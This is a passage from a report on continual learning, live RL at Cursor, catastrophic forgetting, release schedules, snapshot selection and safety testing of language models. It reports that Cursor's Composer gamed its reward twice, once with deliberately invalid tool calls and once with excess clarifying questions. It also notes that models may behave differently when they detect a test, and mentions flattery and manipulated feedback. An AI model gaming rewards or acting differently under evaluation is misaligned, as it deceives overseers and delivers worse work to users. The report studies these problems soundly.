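Test-time training has the same problem as private copies while the task lasts, because the changed parameters belong to one conversation. Training once on a whole prompt also quadruples the compute needed to process it. Designers can limit both problems by changing only part of the model. In Google's experimental Hope architecture, some parts change quickly to handle the immediate context, others change more slowly, and deep layers stay mostly fixed, according to IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*. Hope beat a standard model on language and common-sense tests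 in Google's own evaluation. Gabe Goodhart, who works on open AI models at IBM, told IBM's magazine that the results do not solve the problem of forgetting.

For a model of K2.5's size with 1,000 users, the options compare like this:

| Option | What it can learn | Extra arithmetic | Parameters to store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes or history in the prompt | what fits into words | processing the notes each time | 2 terabytes |
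| One shared model, updated periodically | what many users have in common | 3f times serving | 2 terabytes |
| An adapter per user | one user's facts and preferences | 2f times serving | 2.1 terabytes |
| A full copy per user | anything further training can teach | 3f times serving, with no shared reading of parameters | 2 petabytes |
| Test-time training | patterns in the current task | 3 times serving for each token trained on | 2 terabytes and temporary changes |

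### Moving new parameters to the serving machines

A company with a shared model has to copy each update to every machine that serves it. Moonshot does this with checkpoint-engine, a program that replaces the parameters in serving software while it runs. Moonshot says the program updates Kimi K2 across thousands of chips in about 20 seconds. In its benchmarks, an update with 8-bit parameters took 14 seconds on 16 chips and 16 seconds on 256, so the time hardly grows with the number of chips.

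Others have since reported shorter times. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) describes a method in which the training machines send each serving machine its parameters directly. The method cut the time for K2 from 53 seconds to 7.2, but it needs an extra 32 gigabytes of ordinary memory for each training process. vLLM (2026), another project that develops serving software, moved K2 at 16-bit precision from 256 training chips to 128 serving chips in 7.5 seconds.

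Long distances make this harder. For Composer 2, Cursor used four clusters in different parts of the world, and the training run produced a new one-terabyte snapshot every few minutes. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied the serving infrastructure, told Sequoia Capital that only some of the parameters change in each RL step. Fireworks therefore sent just the changes, which could be 20 times smaller than the full model, and the copy at the other end was still bit-for-bit identical. A transfer usually took less than a minute, and the servers paused for about 30 seconds to swap the parameters.

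A 30-second pause every five hours takes up less than 0.2% of the time, but a pause every five minutes would take up 10%. Ongoing conversations are also a problem, because their key-value caches were computed with the old parameters. The company can recompute the caches, let the old snapshot finish those conversations, or accept using the old caches with the new parameters.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

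Cursor has trained Composer on its customers' reactions, a method it calls real-time RL. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Cursor first used it on Tab, its code-completion model.

Each cycle starts with a snapshot that is already serving users. Cursor's software records how people respond to the snapshot's answers. After collecting billions of tokens, Cursor converts the responses into rewards and uses them to update all of the model's parameters. It then runs automatic tests on the new snapshot, including its own CursorBench, and deploys the snapshot if it finds no significant regressions. The cycle takes about five hours, so users of the Auto setting, in which Cursor picks the model, can get several versions in a day.

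Cursor does this because simulations leave out the user. Engineers can reproduce a programmer's computer quite faithfully, but the person who gives the instructions and judges the work is much harder to simulate. Cassano says models can also sometimes detect a simulation and behave differently in it.

The short cycle keeps the training data fresh. RL calculates each update as if the current snapshot had written the answers. If an older one did, the software has to weight each token by

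probability under the current snapshot ÷ probability under the snapshot that wrote it

A token that had a probability of 1% when the answer was generated and has 10% now counts ten times as much. A few such tokens can dominate an update, so many methods cap the ratio, but then the model learns less from old answers. Jackson and colleagues add that stale data would make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Their signal is noisy even with fresh data, so each update needs a large batch.

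In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of stale data on a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B. They trained an adapter as the model tried to follow its rules while a second model attacked it in changing ways. With one common RL method, keeping answers for up to 25 updates gave better results than discarding them after one, but training collapsed at 50. A method that also learned from written feedback still worked at 50.

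Even the same snapshot can give different probabilities in training and in serving. Computers round decimal numbers, so a long sum can change slightly if the training and serving software add the numbers in different orders. In a mixture-of-experts model, this tiny difference can send a token to another expert, and the training software then updates an expert that wasn't used for that token in serving. To prevent this, the serving software can record which experts it used and send that record to the training software.

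Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, in which different users get different versions at the same time:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edits that stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

These are the company's own figures, without sample sizes or margins of error. The changes in user behaviour are small, but they could add up if each of several daily updates brought further gains. The measures may also be close to what the training rewards. Part of the reward comes from Composer's edits, and Cassano declined to describe the rest, so it's hard to tell how much better the model became at anything else.

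Composer twice learned to earn reward without doing better work, a problem known as reward hacking. In one case, Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the penalty for failing. Cursor now counts invalid calls as bad examples.

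In the other case, Composer put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. It received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it asked more and edited less. Cursor noticed in its monitoring that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also harder for a model to get away with, because real users notice bad work. The second point holds only if users' dissatisfaction affects the reward. In both of Cursor's cases it did not, because Cursor had discarded the relevant examples or attached no penalty to them. Engineers had to find the problem and fix the reward, as they would in a simulation, but customers received the bad answers in the meantime.

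Live RL is also less efficient than the factor 1 + 3f implies. Cassano said the training chips sit idle for long periods because each step has to wait for fresh data. If they worked one hour in five and sat idle otherwise, the training part of the bill would be five times as high. Each request also gives only one answer to learn from. In a simulation, the developer can have the model try the same task 16 or 128 times and compare the attempts, without exposing users to the bad ones.

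Cursor trains Composer in simulations first. Nobody would use a bad model for long enough to train it, so live RL can only improve a model that is already good. The five-hour cycle of live RL may have to get longer. Users now usually respond to an edit within an hour, but Cursor expects its agents to work alone for several hours at a time.

### What a model forgets when it learns

Training on new material often makes a model worse at things it could do before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The training changes parameters that older abilities also depend on, and nothing in the new data would change them back.

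In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on 20 invented facts, one after another. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. After the last fact, they tested the model on the other 19. It answered 1% of the questions correctly when they had trained it on the same statement of each fact in two formats, and 46% when they had used 24 varied examples of each fact, including paraphrases, questions and consequences. The unchanged model answered 91% correctly with the fact in its prompt, though the marking was more lenient.

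The researchers then taught the model one fact followed by ten others, changing the teaching method for the first fact and the later ones independently. How they taught the first fact made no clear difference to how well the model remembered it. When they taught the later facts with varied examples, the model still answered 44% to 48% of questions about the first fact correctly, compared with only 8% to 9% when they used repeated statements. A company that trains on live use has limited control over what data arrives next, so the model can forget even a carefully taught fact if a later batch of data is narrow.

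Some of the lost knowledge is still in the parameters. O'Neill and colleagues found 54 cases in which a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact. In the median case, the model still had 69% of the boost that training had given to the log-probability of the original statement. In *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found something similar with classification tasks. They trained small models on a series of tasks, froze everything except the output layer, which turns the model's internal results into tokens, and retrained that layer. This closed about three quarters of the gap to a model trained on all the tasks together. It closed 96% to 99% of the gap if the earlier training had used replay, which mixes old material into the new training data, or distillation, in which the model learns to imitate another model's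 outputs, often those of its own earlier version. Retraining the output layer still requires examples of the old tasks, so it is more useful for locating the damage than for preventing it.

Replay can prevent much of the forgetting. In experiments reported in *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), it raised the share of a first task that a model retained after five later updates from 19.3% to 84.8%. But a model that retains more may learn new tasks less well. In a series of six tasks with an 8-billion-parameter model, replay preserved at least 94% of every earlier task, while recall of each newly taught task fell from 76% at the start of the series to 38% at the end. General abilities also declined. Over one such series, the score on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, fell by 13.7 points, and most of that loss came with the first task.

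Keeping everything in the prompt doesn't reliably prevent forgetting either. In the experiment by Fallah and colleagues, the model succeeded 24.1% of the time with examples of earlier attacks in its prompt and 27.2% without them. The best-trained adapter reached 75.2% and lost about half as much on earlier scenarios as the model with examples did. The experiment covered only one small model on one kind of task, against an opponent that kept adapting. Tablan and colleagues got large gains from notes on a task where the model lacked factual knowledge. The two results are compatible if notes are better for rules that a model can look up and training is better for habits that it has to apply under pressure.

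### Manipulated feedback and expired tests

People who know that their reactions train a model can deliberately steer it. For example, a group with many accounts could approve of insecure code or of answers that recommend its product. In a shared model, this would affect every user. Separate adapters would limit the effect to the users who caused it, but would also let a user train away the model's refusals. Cursor's published results do not cover deliberate manipulation.

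Honest feedback can mislead too, because people like agreement. OpenAI had to withdraw a GPT-4o update in 2025 after the model became too flattering. Notes need protection for the same reasons. The system that Tablan and colleagues tested rejects malicious contributions. Their agent could save a lesson only after a task had ended and been judged, so that it didn't record a confident mistake as a rule.

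Updating a deployed model makes it harder to test, even if all the feedback is good. Liu and colleagues consider this the main drawback, ahead of chip time, because benchmark reports, safety reviews and customers' own checks all refer to one exact set of parameters. A company that releases a snapshot every five hours goes through about 34 in a week. If outside testers need a week, their report will describe a model that the public used for about five hours. Even during a 24-hour review, like the one Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, Cursor would replace its snapshot four times.

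Automatic tests in every cycle help, but they can miss a slow decline. Suppose a company rejects any update that lowers a score by more than one point, and each update lowers it by a tenth of a point. All 34 updates in a week would pass, and the model would end the week 3.4 points worse. Comparing each snapshot with a fixed older one, as well as with the previous one, would reveal the decline.

Liu and colleagues propose a way to keep the tested file intact. In a model rounded to 4 bits, each stored value stands for a small range of possible values. They train the model only within those ranges, so rounding the updated parameters gives back the original file, bit for bit. The company can store the update separately and remove it at any time. They state that the updated model is a different model and that the original's test results do not carry over to it. The company can therefore reliably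 undo a bad update, but each update still needs its own tests.

Goodhart argues that users trust a model with frozen parameters because what worked yesterday still works today, and that a model that kept learning could behave differently for each of them. A company with a thousand adapters would have to test a thousand slightly different models. But freezing the parameters doesn't fully prevent changes in behavior. In Tablan and colleagues' experiment, notes more than doubled an agent's success rate without changing any parameters, and a store of notes can presumably change what an agent is willing to do as well. A developer that lets a model write its own notes should test it with a full store as well as an empty one.

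### Whether models need to learn on the job

In June 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that the lack of continual learning was a major obstacle to general AI and that developers would not overcome it within a few years. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. In August 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the problem might be easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

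Patel argues that a good human employee becomes useful over months by picking up the context of the job. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) pointed to all the work that companies put into teaching models particular skills, such as using a web browser or Excel, before release. He argued that companies wouldn't need to do this if they were close to a system that learns like a person. Jessy Lin, a co-founder of the AI memory start-up Engram, told Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* that models now lack an understanding of new and changing contexts more than they lack raw intelligence. In a March 2026 paper covered in The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don’t learn on their own*, Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik called for systems that keep learning after deployment by watching and by acting, with a controller to manage the two.

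By contrast, Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* treats very long prompts as a possible route to continual learning. The amount of text models can take in has been growing 30-fold a year, and models have become better at using it. At 30,000 tokens a day, a context of 15 million tokens would hold 500 days of work, enough for most people to learn a job. *Prosaic Continual Learning* likewise predicts that notes and long contexts will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027 without any new training method.

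A drawback of long contexts is that they add computation for every new token. By the attention formula in the previous section, a model with K2's dimensions does about 870,000 extra FLOP for each earlier token whenever it processes a new one. After roughly 220,000 new tokens, keeping an old token in the context has taken as much arithmetic as training on it once. With 15 million tokens in the context, each new token would take about 200 times as much arithmetic as it does with a short text. More efficient forms of attention lower these figures, and one pass of training is rarely enough to teach a fact. Still, a company would have good reason to fetch a few relevant notes instead of keeping everything in the context.

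In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still held that current models are less productive because they learn poorly. He remarked that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't do the work of his video editor. By November 2026, however, he had changed his forecast and expected superintelligence by 2030, because AI research, like mathematics, has many results that a computer can check. On this view, models with frozen parameters could do the research that leads to models that learn better.

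The past year supports him on mathematics, where models improved without learning on the job. It is weaker evidence about work like video editing, where much of the skill is knowing what one client wants. The 2026 experiments don't show that developers can reliably train such knowledge into a large model while it serves users, and Douglas's prediction looks unlikely to come true on time.

Most developers can release new snapshots frequently instead of training the model while it serves users. A company can collect data from several weeks of use, mix it with older training data to limit forgetting, and run the full set of tests on one new snapshot. New facts reach the parameters some weeks late, but the company can include them in the prompt until then.

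## Choosing which snapshots to release and how often

From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6.2 in November 2026, OpenAI released a new numbered version of its main model about every seven weeks. Pre-training a frontier model takes months, so a company that releases this often has to run several pre-training jobs at once or base several releases on each. Some developers openly reuse a pre-trained model this way, because new post-training is usually cheaper and faster than pre-training again.

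### Several releases from one pre-trained model

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives rough figures for a reasoning model: $20 million for pre-training and $2 million for post-training. At those prices, four releases from one pre-trained model would cost $28 million, compared with $88 million for four models trained from scratch. The percentage saved shrinks as post-training costs grow. If each round of post-training cost $20 million, the totals would be $100 million and $160 million. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers can increase post-training compute tenfold every four months, so rounds could reach that cost quickly.

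Epoch AI uses the same figures to explain why GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a little over five months earlier. Until about September 2024, most developers used around 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New methods for training models to reason then let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. OpenAI could have applied these methods to GPT-4.5, but experiments on a larger model take more time and compute, and Anthropic's models were already ahead at coding. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI therefore post-trained a smaller model as far as it could in the time it had.

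These are outside estimates, and the cost of serving may have mattered more than Epoch AI allows, since a smaller model is cheaper to run. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in its API, the service through which customers' software calls a model, and announced only 46 days later that it would withdraw the model from it.

Cursor built both Composer 2, released in March 2026, and Composer 2.5 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, so it did not pay for the original pre-training. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, it trained both the same way, with further pre-training on code and then RL in a simulation of its own tools. For Composer 2.5, it used 25 times as many synthetic tasks and added written feedback during RL, such as a list of better tools after the model called the wrong one. Cursor is now training new models from scratch, so it may soon stop using K2.5.

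DeepSeek's *Change Log* describes reuse most plainly. The 31 July 2026 version of V4-Flash has the same architecture and size as its April preview, and DeepSeek changed only the post-training. In DeepSeek's own tests, the new version did far better at agent tasks than the April preview of V4-Pro, the larger model in the family.

Post-training can't fix everything, though. Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane (2026), in *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B*, describe a Tamil chat model with 2.5 billion parameters, which they built along with a smaller predecessor for about $13,900. They looked at 26 everyday facts that an early version got wrong in chat. For 14 of them, the pre-trained model usually ranked the right answer first among four options, so better post-training might help the chat model get those facts right. The pre-trained model may never have learned the other 12.

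### Revenue, faults and rivals

An early release brings in money sooner. According to its Gemini API changelog, Google began charging for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 4 April 2025, more than ten weeks before it released the stable version.

Users also find faults that tests miss. DeepSeek released V3.1-Terminus in September 2025, a month after V3.1, because users had complained that V3.1 mixed Chinese with English and produced strange characters. Agaram's developers opened an early version to the public for four days in October 2026. In the first two days, about two thirds of its replies failed. Incoherent or off-topic replies (205) outnumbered wrong facts (45). Almost half the messages were in Tamil typed with Latin letters. Users' votes were a poor guide to quality because people approved of fluent Tamil that was wrong.

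Competition affects release timing. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 28 days after GPT-5.1 and 23 days after Google's Gemini 3 Pro. 9to5Mac describes it as a "code red" release in response to Gemini. OpenAI is unlikely to have developed the whole model in 23 days, so Gemini probably influenced the release date more than the model.

Frequent releases make more work for customers, who have to check each time that their software still works. Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash on 21 July 2026, 3.7 on 13 August and 3.8 on 2 September. A customer who needed a month to test a model would still have been testing 3.6 when 3.7 came out. The developer has the same problem with its own tests. The time needed for proper testing is therefore a better guide to the release schedule than how quickly the company can produce another snapshot.

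### Main releases in 2025 and 2026

The dates are for access through the API unless the entry gives another form of access.

| Developer | Date | Release | Same pre-trained model as another release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 27 Feb 2025 | GPT-4.5, research preview | not in changelog |
| | 7 Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | inferred: smaller than GPT-4.5's |
| | 13 Nov and 11 Dec 2025 | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 | inferred: possibly GPT-5's |
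| | 24 Feb 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | inferred: new or further pre-training |
| | 5 Mar and 24 Apr 2026 | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 | not in changelog |
| | 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | press report: yes, with unnamed earlier versions |
| | 3 Sept 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, limited access first | inferred: new or further pre-training |
| | 17 Nov 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | unclear |
| Anthropic (Mythos and Fable) | 7 Apr 2026 | Mythos Preview, limited access | unclear |
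| | June 2026 | Fable 5, Mythos 5 | unclear |
| | between June and Nov 2026 | Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 | stated: the two have identical parameters |
| | Nov 2026 | Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | unclear |
| Google | 25 Mar 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, experimental (stable 17 June) | not in changelog |
| | 18 Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, preview | not in changelog |
| | 19 Feb 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, preview | not in changelog |
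| | 19 May to 2 Sept 2026 | Gemini 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash | not in changelog |
| | 13 Oct 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | not in changelog |
| DeepSeek | 20 Jan and 28 May 2025 | R1, R1-0528 | inferred from the names |
| | 21 Aug and 22 Sept 2025 | V3.1, V3.1-Terminus | inferred from the description |
| | 1 Dec 2025 | V3.2 | not in changelog |
| | 24 Apr 2026 | V4-Pro and V4-Flash, preview | not in changelog |
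| | 31 July 2026 | V4-Flash-0731 | stated: yes, the April preview's |
| | 10 Sept 2026 | V4.1-Flash | stated: new architecture |
| | 17 Oct 2026 | V4.1-Flash-1017 | inferred from the name |

OpenAI's dates up to July 2026 come from its *Changelog*. The last two come from Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) and Rojas's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026). OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra but sold a smaller model, GPT-6.1 Sol, whose prices appear in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026).

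Most inferences about OpenAI rest on figures that its chief scientist, Pachocki, published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November 2026. They give the pre-training loss of 13 models, meaning how badly each one predicted a fixed set of text from OpenAI's own code before post-training. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that pre-training changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from GPT-4.5, and improved from GPT-5.3 onwards.

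Comparing losses doesn't show whether a new model reuses an older one's pre-training. Separately trained models can predict text equally well, and a company can lower the loss by continuing pre-training from an old snapshot. *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, lists a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026 for the model. This implies some training on recent text but not that OpenAI started from random parameters. The clearest claim comes second-hand from Techzine, which reported that GPT-5.6 was the last model with its architecture and pre-training but didn't name the others that shared them.

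### Choosing among the candidates

A post-training run can produce dozens of snapshots, and the last is not always the best. Agaram's developers, for example, used the snapshot from the first epoch (one pass through the data) of their fourth round of fine-tuning for the public preview, partly because the one from the second did worse on a safety question.

Before it sees any scores, the developer should write down how it will choose which snapshots to release. The rule needs minimum requirements for every snapshot and a measure for ranking those that pass. Some of the minimums should protect what the current release already does well. Otherwise, a large gain in coding can hide a loss in translation or safety.

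The developer should then run the same tests, with the same settings, on every candidate. After choosing one, it freezes that snapshot and records a hash, a short code computed from the file that would change if anyone altered the file. It runs a final test only after that, on questions it didn't use in training or in choosing the snapshot.

The final test is necessary because the winner's earlier score is partly luck. Suppose ten snapshots are equally good and would each answer half of all possible questions well. On a test of 100 questions, each score has a standard error of

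√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100) = 0.05, or 5 points

If the errors are independent, the highest of ten scores will on average be 1.54 standard errors too high, so the top-scoring snapshot will appear to get about 58% right. The exaggeration is smaller when all the snapshots answer the same questions, because their scores then share some of the error.

Something like this happened with Agaram. Kimi K3, which marked the replies, rated 57 of 100 from the preview snapshot as usable, compared with 45 for a much earlier snapshot. When it marked the same preview replies three more times, it rated 46, 49 and 52 as usable.

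### How Agaram's rule gave way

For the final version of Agaram, the developers wrote a detailed rule before they began their pilot runs. A snapshot was eligible only if

- its translations in both directions scored within 1.0 point of the preview version's on chrF, which measures how many character sequences a translation shares with a reference
- it made no mistakes on a set of questions about its own identity and another set about users in crisis
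- it used tools at least as well as the preview version

Among the eligible snapshots, they would take the earliest one within 2 points of the best chat score.

No snapshot was eligible. Every candidate from step 700 to the last, at step 1,029, failed one identity question. When a user falsely claimed that the model had earlier called itself Gemma, Google's model, the model agreed. Kumaresan and colleagues waived that question. Step 700 was then the earliest snapshot with a chat score close enough to the best, so they froze it.

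They had also written 100 questions that no model had been given until then. Kimi K3 compared step 700's answers with those of two older versions, judging each pair in both orders. To pass, step 700 had to win by at least 10 percentage points against each version, with the whole 95% confidence interval above zero. It beat the preview version by 30 points, with an interval from 14.5 to 45. It did not pass against the other version, but they released it anyway. They had originally planned 200 questions, which would have made the interval about 30% narrower and might have settled the second comparison.

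The paper lists the waiver, the smaller test and the release decision among five departures from the written plans. Another departure followed a short trial of extra training on the preview's failures. The team had planned to abandon this approach if the trial failed. The trial did fail, but the team trained another round because it had promised visitors that their feedback would improve the model. None of the four snapshots it kept met the requirement for tool use.

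The waiver was defensible because the mistake is minor in a small chat model, every remaining candidate made it, and the paper reports it as an unsolved fault. But the developers decided they could waive the question only after they knew it was the last obstacle to a release, when it was hard to judge fairly whether the question mattered. Keeping to the rule would have taken fairly little compute, since the final run took nine hours on a single H100, although another run might have failed on something else.

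An earlier decision shows the benefit of sticking to a rule. One version scored 44.5 on chat, up from 40.5 for the preview version, but its score for translating English into Tamil had fallen from 54.3 to 47.6. The developers rejected that version and looked for causes. Translation made up only 1.4% of the text the model had learned to write, so for the next run they raised the share to about a fifth and changed several other things. The released model scored 56.9 for translation.

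Three people made five exceptions even though they had no investors to satisfy. A frontier company has much more to lose from a delay, and its staff will find reasons why a failed test was badly designed or unimportant. Some of those reasons will be right, so a rule without exceptions would not last long. It is better to decide in advance which requirements nobody may waive, to let someone outside the launch team decide whether to waive the others, and to publish each waiver with the failed result. If a company rewrites the requirement instead, readers of the system card will see only that the model passed.

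### Names, aliases and retirement dates

The label on a release tells customers how long they can rely on it. Companies use the terms differently, but the usual meanings are these:

| Label | Usual meaning | Can the model behind the name change? |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental | an early version for trying out, with little or no notice before withdrawal | yes |
| Preview | open to many users, often for payment, but not final | yes |
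| Stable, or generally available | ready for use in products | rarely before retirement |
| Pinned version | one particular snapshot | no, until retirement |
| Moving alias | whichever snapshot is current | yes, that is its purpose |
| Retirement date | the day the company plans to stop serving the version | the date itself may move |

OpenAI offers models under aliases, which can move to a new snapshot, and under dated names, which pin one snapshot. In January 2026, it moved the alias gpt-realtime-mini to a December snapshot and kept the October snapshot available under its dated name. Another alias, chat-latest, follows the model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI recommends that products use a different model name.

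A model name that includes a date does not always keep referring to the same version. In May 2025, Google redirected gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 to a newer version, so customers who requested the March model got the May one. Stable names can be short-lived too. Gemini 3.7 Flash became generally available on 13 August 2026, and eight weeks later Google was redirecting requests for it to 3.8 Flash. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, Google deprecated Gemini 4 Argon on 1 December, seven weeks after releasing it.

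Companies sometimes move retirement dates earlier and sometimes later. Google's *Model versions and lifecycle* at one point listed 17 June 2026 as the retirement date for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the company's cloud service. In April 2026, Google postponed the date to 16 October, according to its *Vertex AI release notes*. DeepSeek kept V4-Pro available after its planned September retirement because customers asked for it.

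A customer with a working product needs a pinned version and a retirement date far enough away to test the replacement. The customer should also find out whether the old model name will then stop working or redirect to another model. If the name stops working, the software fails visibly, whereas a redirect keeps it running on a model the customer hasn't tested. A redirect is convenient for a chatbot, but it can ruin a study by changing the model partway through.

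Results can change even when a researcher uses a pinned snapshot. In March 2026, OpenAI fixed a fault in how GPT-5.4 processes images, which improved some results although the name stayed the same. Researchers should record the exact name, the dates and all settings, save the raw answers, and repeat a few early questions at the end of the study to detect changes. After the developer retires the model, others can repeat the experiment only if they have a downloaded copy of the parameters and run it with the same software.

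### Training snapshots published for science

Some developers publish snapshots from training as well as the final model. An early example is Pythia, a family of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters that the research group EleutherAI released in 2023 with 154 training snapshots. Researchers can test the snapshots to see when an ability appears during training.

Ai2 does the same for Olmo 3. Apertus 1.5, which Swiss universities and their national supercomputing centre released in 2026, has major intermediate snapshots and separate downloads for the stages of post-training, so researchers can check whether a behaviour came from fine-tuning, RL or preference tuning. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers reused Apertus 1.0, continuing its pre-training for another 4 trillion tokens for the small model and 2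 trillion for the large one.

In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) used such snapshots to study how models learn words. They compared the probabilities of correct and incorrect forms, such as "books" and "book" after "I love", at 27 points in Pythia's training. Correct forms became more likely than incorrect ones within the first 100 million tokens, and the gap levelled off after 1 to 10 billion. By the end of training, correct forms were about 30 to 35 times as likely as incorrect ones.

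The models' internal representations of words settled much later, after more than 100 billion tokens in Pythia and about 2 trillion in Olmo 3. The researchers conclude that models learn grammar before meaning. The evidence that meaning comes later is weaker, because they measured it by how similar a word's representation was to the one in the final snapshot, and that similarity must peak at the end whatever the model has learned. They also could not see when Olmo 3 began to learn word forms, because Ai2 has not released the model's earliest snapshots.

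Leading closed developers keep their snapshots private for commercial reasons, not because of storage. At K2.5's size, 154 snapshots for serving would take up about 320 terabytes, which is little for a company with data centres. Pachocki writes that even publishing OpenAI's loss figures "took some consideration", because it gives competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. A snapshot would help competitors much more, because they could continue its training and sell the result, as Cursor did with K2.5.

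There is also a safety argument against releasing snapshots. A snapshot from before post-training has not learned to refuse harmful requests, and a company can't take it back once people have downloaded it. This argument is weaker for early snapshots, which can do little harm, and for models well behind the frontier. Closed developers could publish those at fairly low risk, or give vetted researchers access without letting them download the files. OpenAI's figures show how well 13 base models predicted text, but without such access, outsiders can't find out when during training a model learned to write an exploit or deceive a tester.

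## Testing snapshots during training

A developer that keeps its snapshots can test them to find out when an ability or a bad habit appeared. By testing before the end of training, the company can also learn early if a model is becoming dangerous, and slow tests, such as trials with human experts, have time to finish before the launch. The results depend on how far training has got. A model that hasn't learned to follow instructions will fail most agent tasks, however much it knows, and one that has learned to refuse will do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge, even if it has plenty.

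### Which tests suit which snapshot

The product branch and the helpful-only branch of post-training need separate tests. The developer should test the release candidate with and without the filters around it. Several of these tests involve red-teaming, in which people or programs act as attackers.

| Snapshot | Tests | What they can show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained model | prediction of new text; short questions with solved examples in the prompt | whether knowledge is growing as expected | what the model could do as an agent after RL |
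| Helpful-only | biology, chemistry, hacking and autonomy tests with tools; expert red-teaming; trials with human participants | roughly the most the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards | how the product will treat users |
| With safety training | harmful and harmless requests; long simulated conversations; tasks that tempt the model to cheat or lie | whether it refuses the right things, and whether its habits are improving | its full ability, because refusals lower scores |
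| Release candidate, filters off | all the automatic tests again | whether earlier results still hold | what the filters add |
| Release candidate, filters on | attacks on the whole product; ordinary requests | what users will get | what happens if the filters fail |

A pre-trained model is awkward to test because it continues text instead of answering, so it may follow a question with more questions. Testers can put solved examples in the prompt, or briefly fine-tune a copy to follow instructions. Both methods understate what the finished model will do, so the scores are mainly useful for comparison with earlier models at the same stage.

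For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic tested several helpful-only snapshots, several with broad safety training, and the release candidate. Some snapshots did better on biology and chemistry, others on hacking or autonomous work. For the biology tests, the company reported the highest score from any snapshot.

The highest of several noisy scores is partly luck, as with the ten equally good snapshots in the previous section, so using it tends to overstate a model's ability. That is a fault when a company is choosing a product, but a reasonable precaution when it is checking whether a model might be dangerous. The noise still makes exact thresholds hard to defend. On one long virology task, Opus 4.6 scored 0.79, just below the threshold of 0.80, but Anthropic released it under its stricter protections anyway. Two older models had scored 0.845 and 0.89 on that task, although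 Opus 4.6 did better than both across the biology tests as a whole.

Trials with people take too long to leave until the final snapshot is ready. In one trial for Opus 4.6, twenty biologists with doctorates had up to 20 hours over three days to plan new laboratory work. Some had the model, and others had only the internet. Anthropic ran its trials and red-teaming on an earlier helpful-only snapshot, then compared automatic test scores to check that the released model had similar abilities. If the released model had scored clearly better, the company would have had to repeat at least part of the human testing.

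The system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports results from the final snapshots unless it notes an exception, and the biology tests are a large one. Anthropic states that it ran its risk evaluations on the final Mythos 5.1 snapshot, then discloses two pages later that several of the biology scores come from an earlier helpful-only snapshot. Most of the red-teaming experts also used that earlier snapshot. Anthropic calls it representative, and it probably was, but a reader who stopped at the general statement would attribute those scores to the wrong snapshot. Naming the snapshot beside every result would prevent this.

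OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a test best suited to a nearly finished model. OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had the new model write its own version of the last answer, and counted the answers that broke OpenAI's rules. The test predicted that forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers and that bad answers about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI also ran the test for GPT-5.5, whose real rates it knew, and the predictions were off by a median factor of 1.2.

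### Testing before and after adding safeguards

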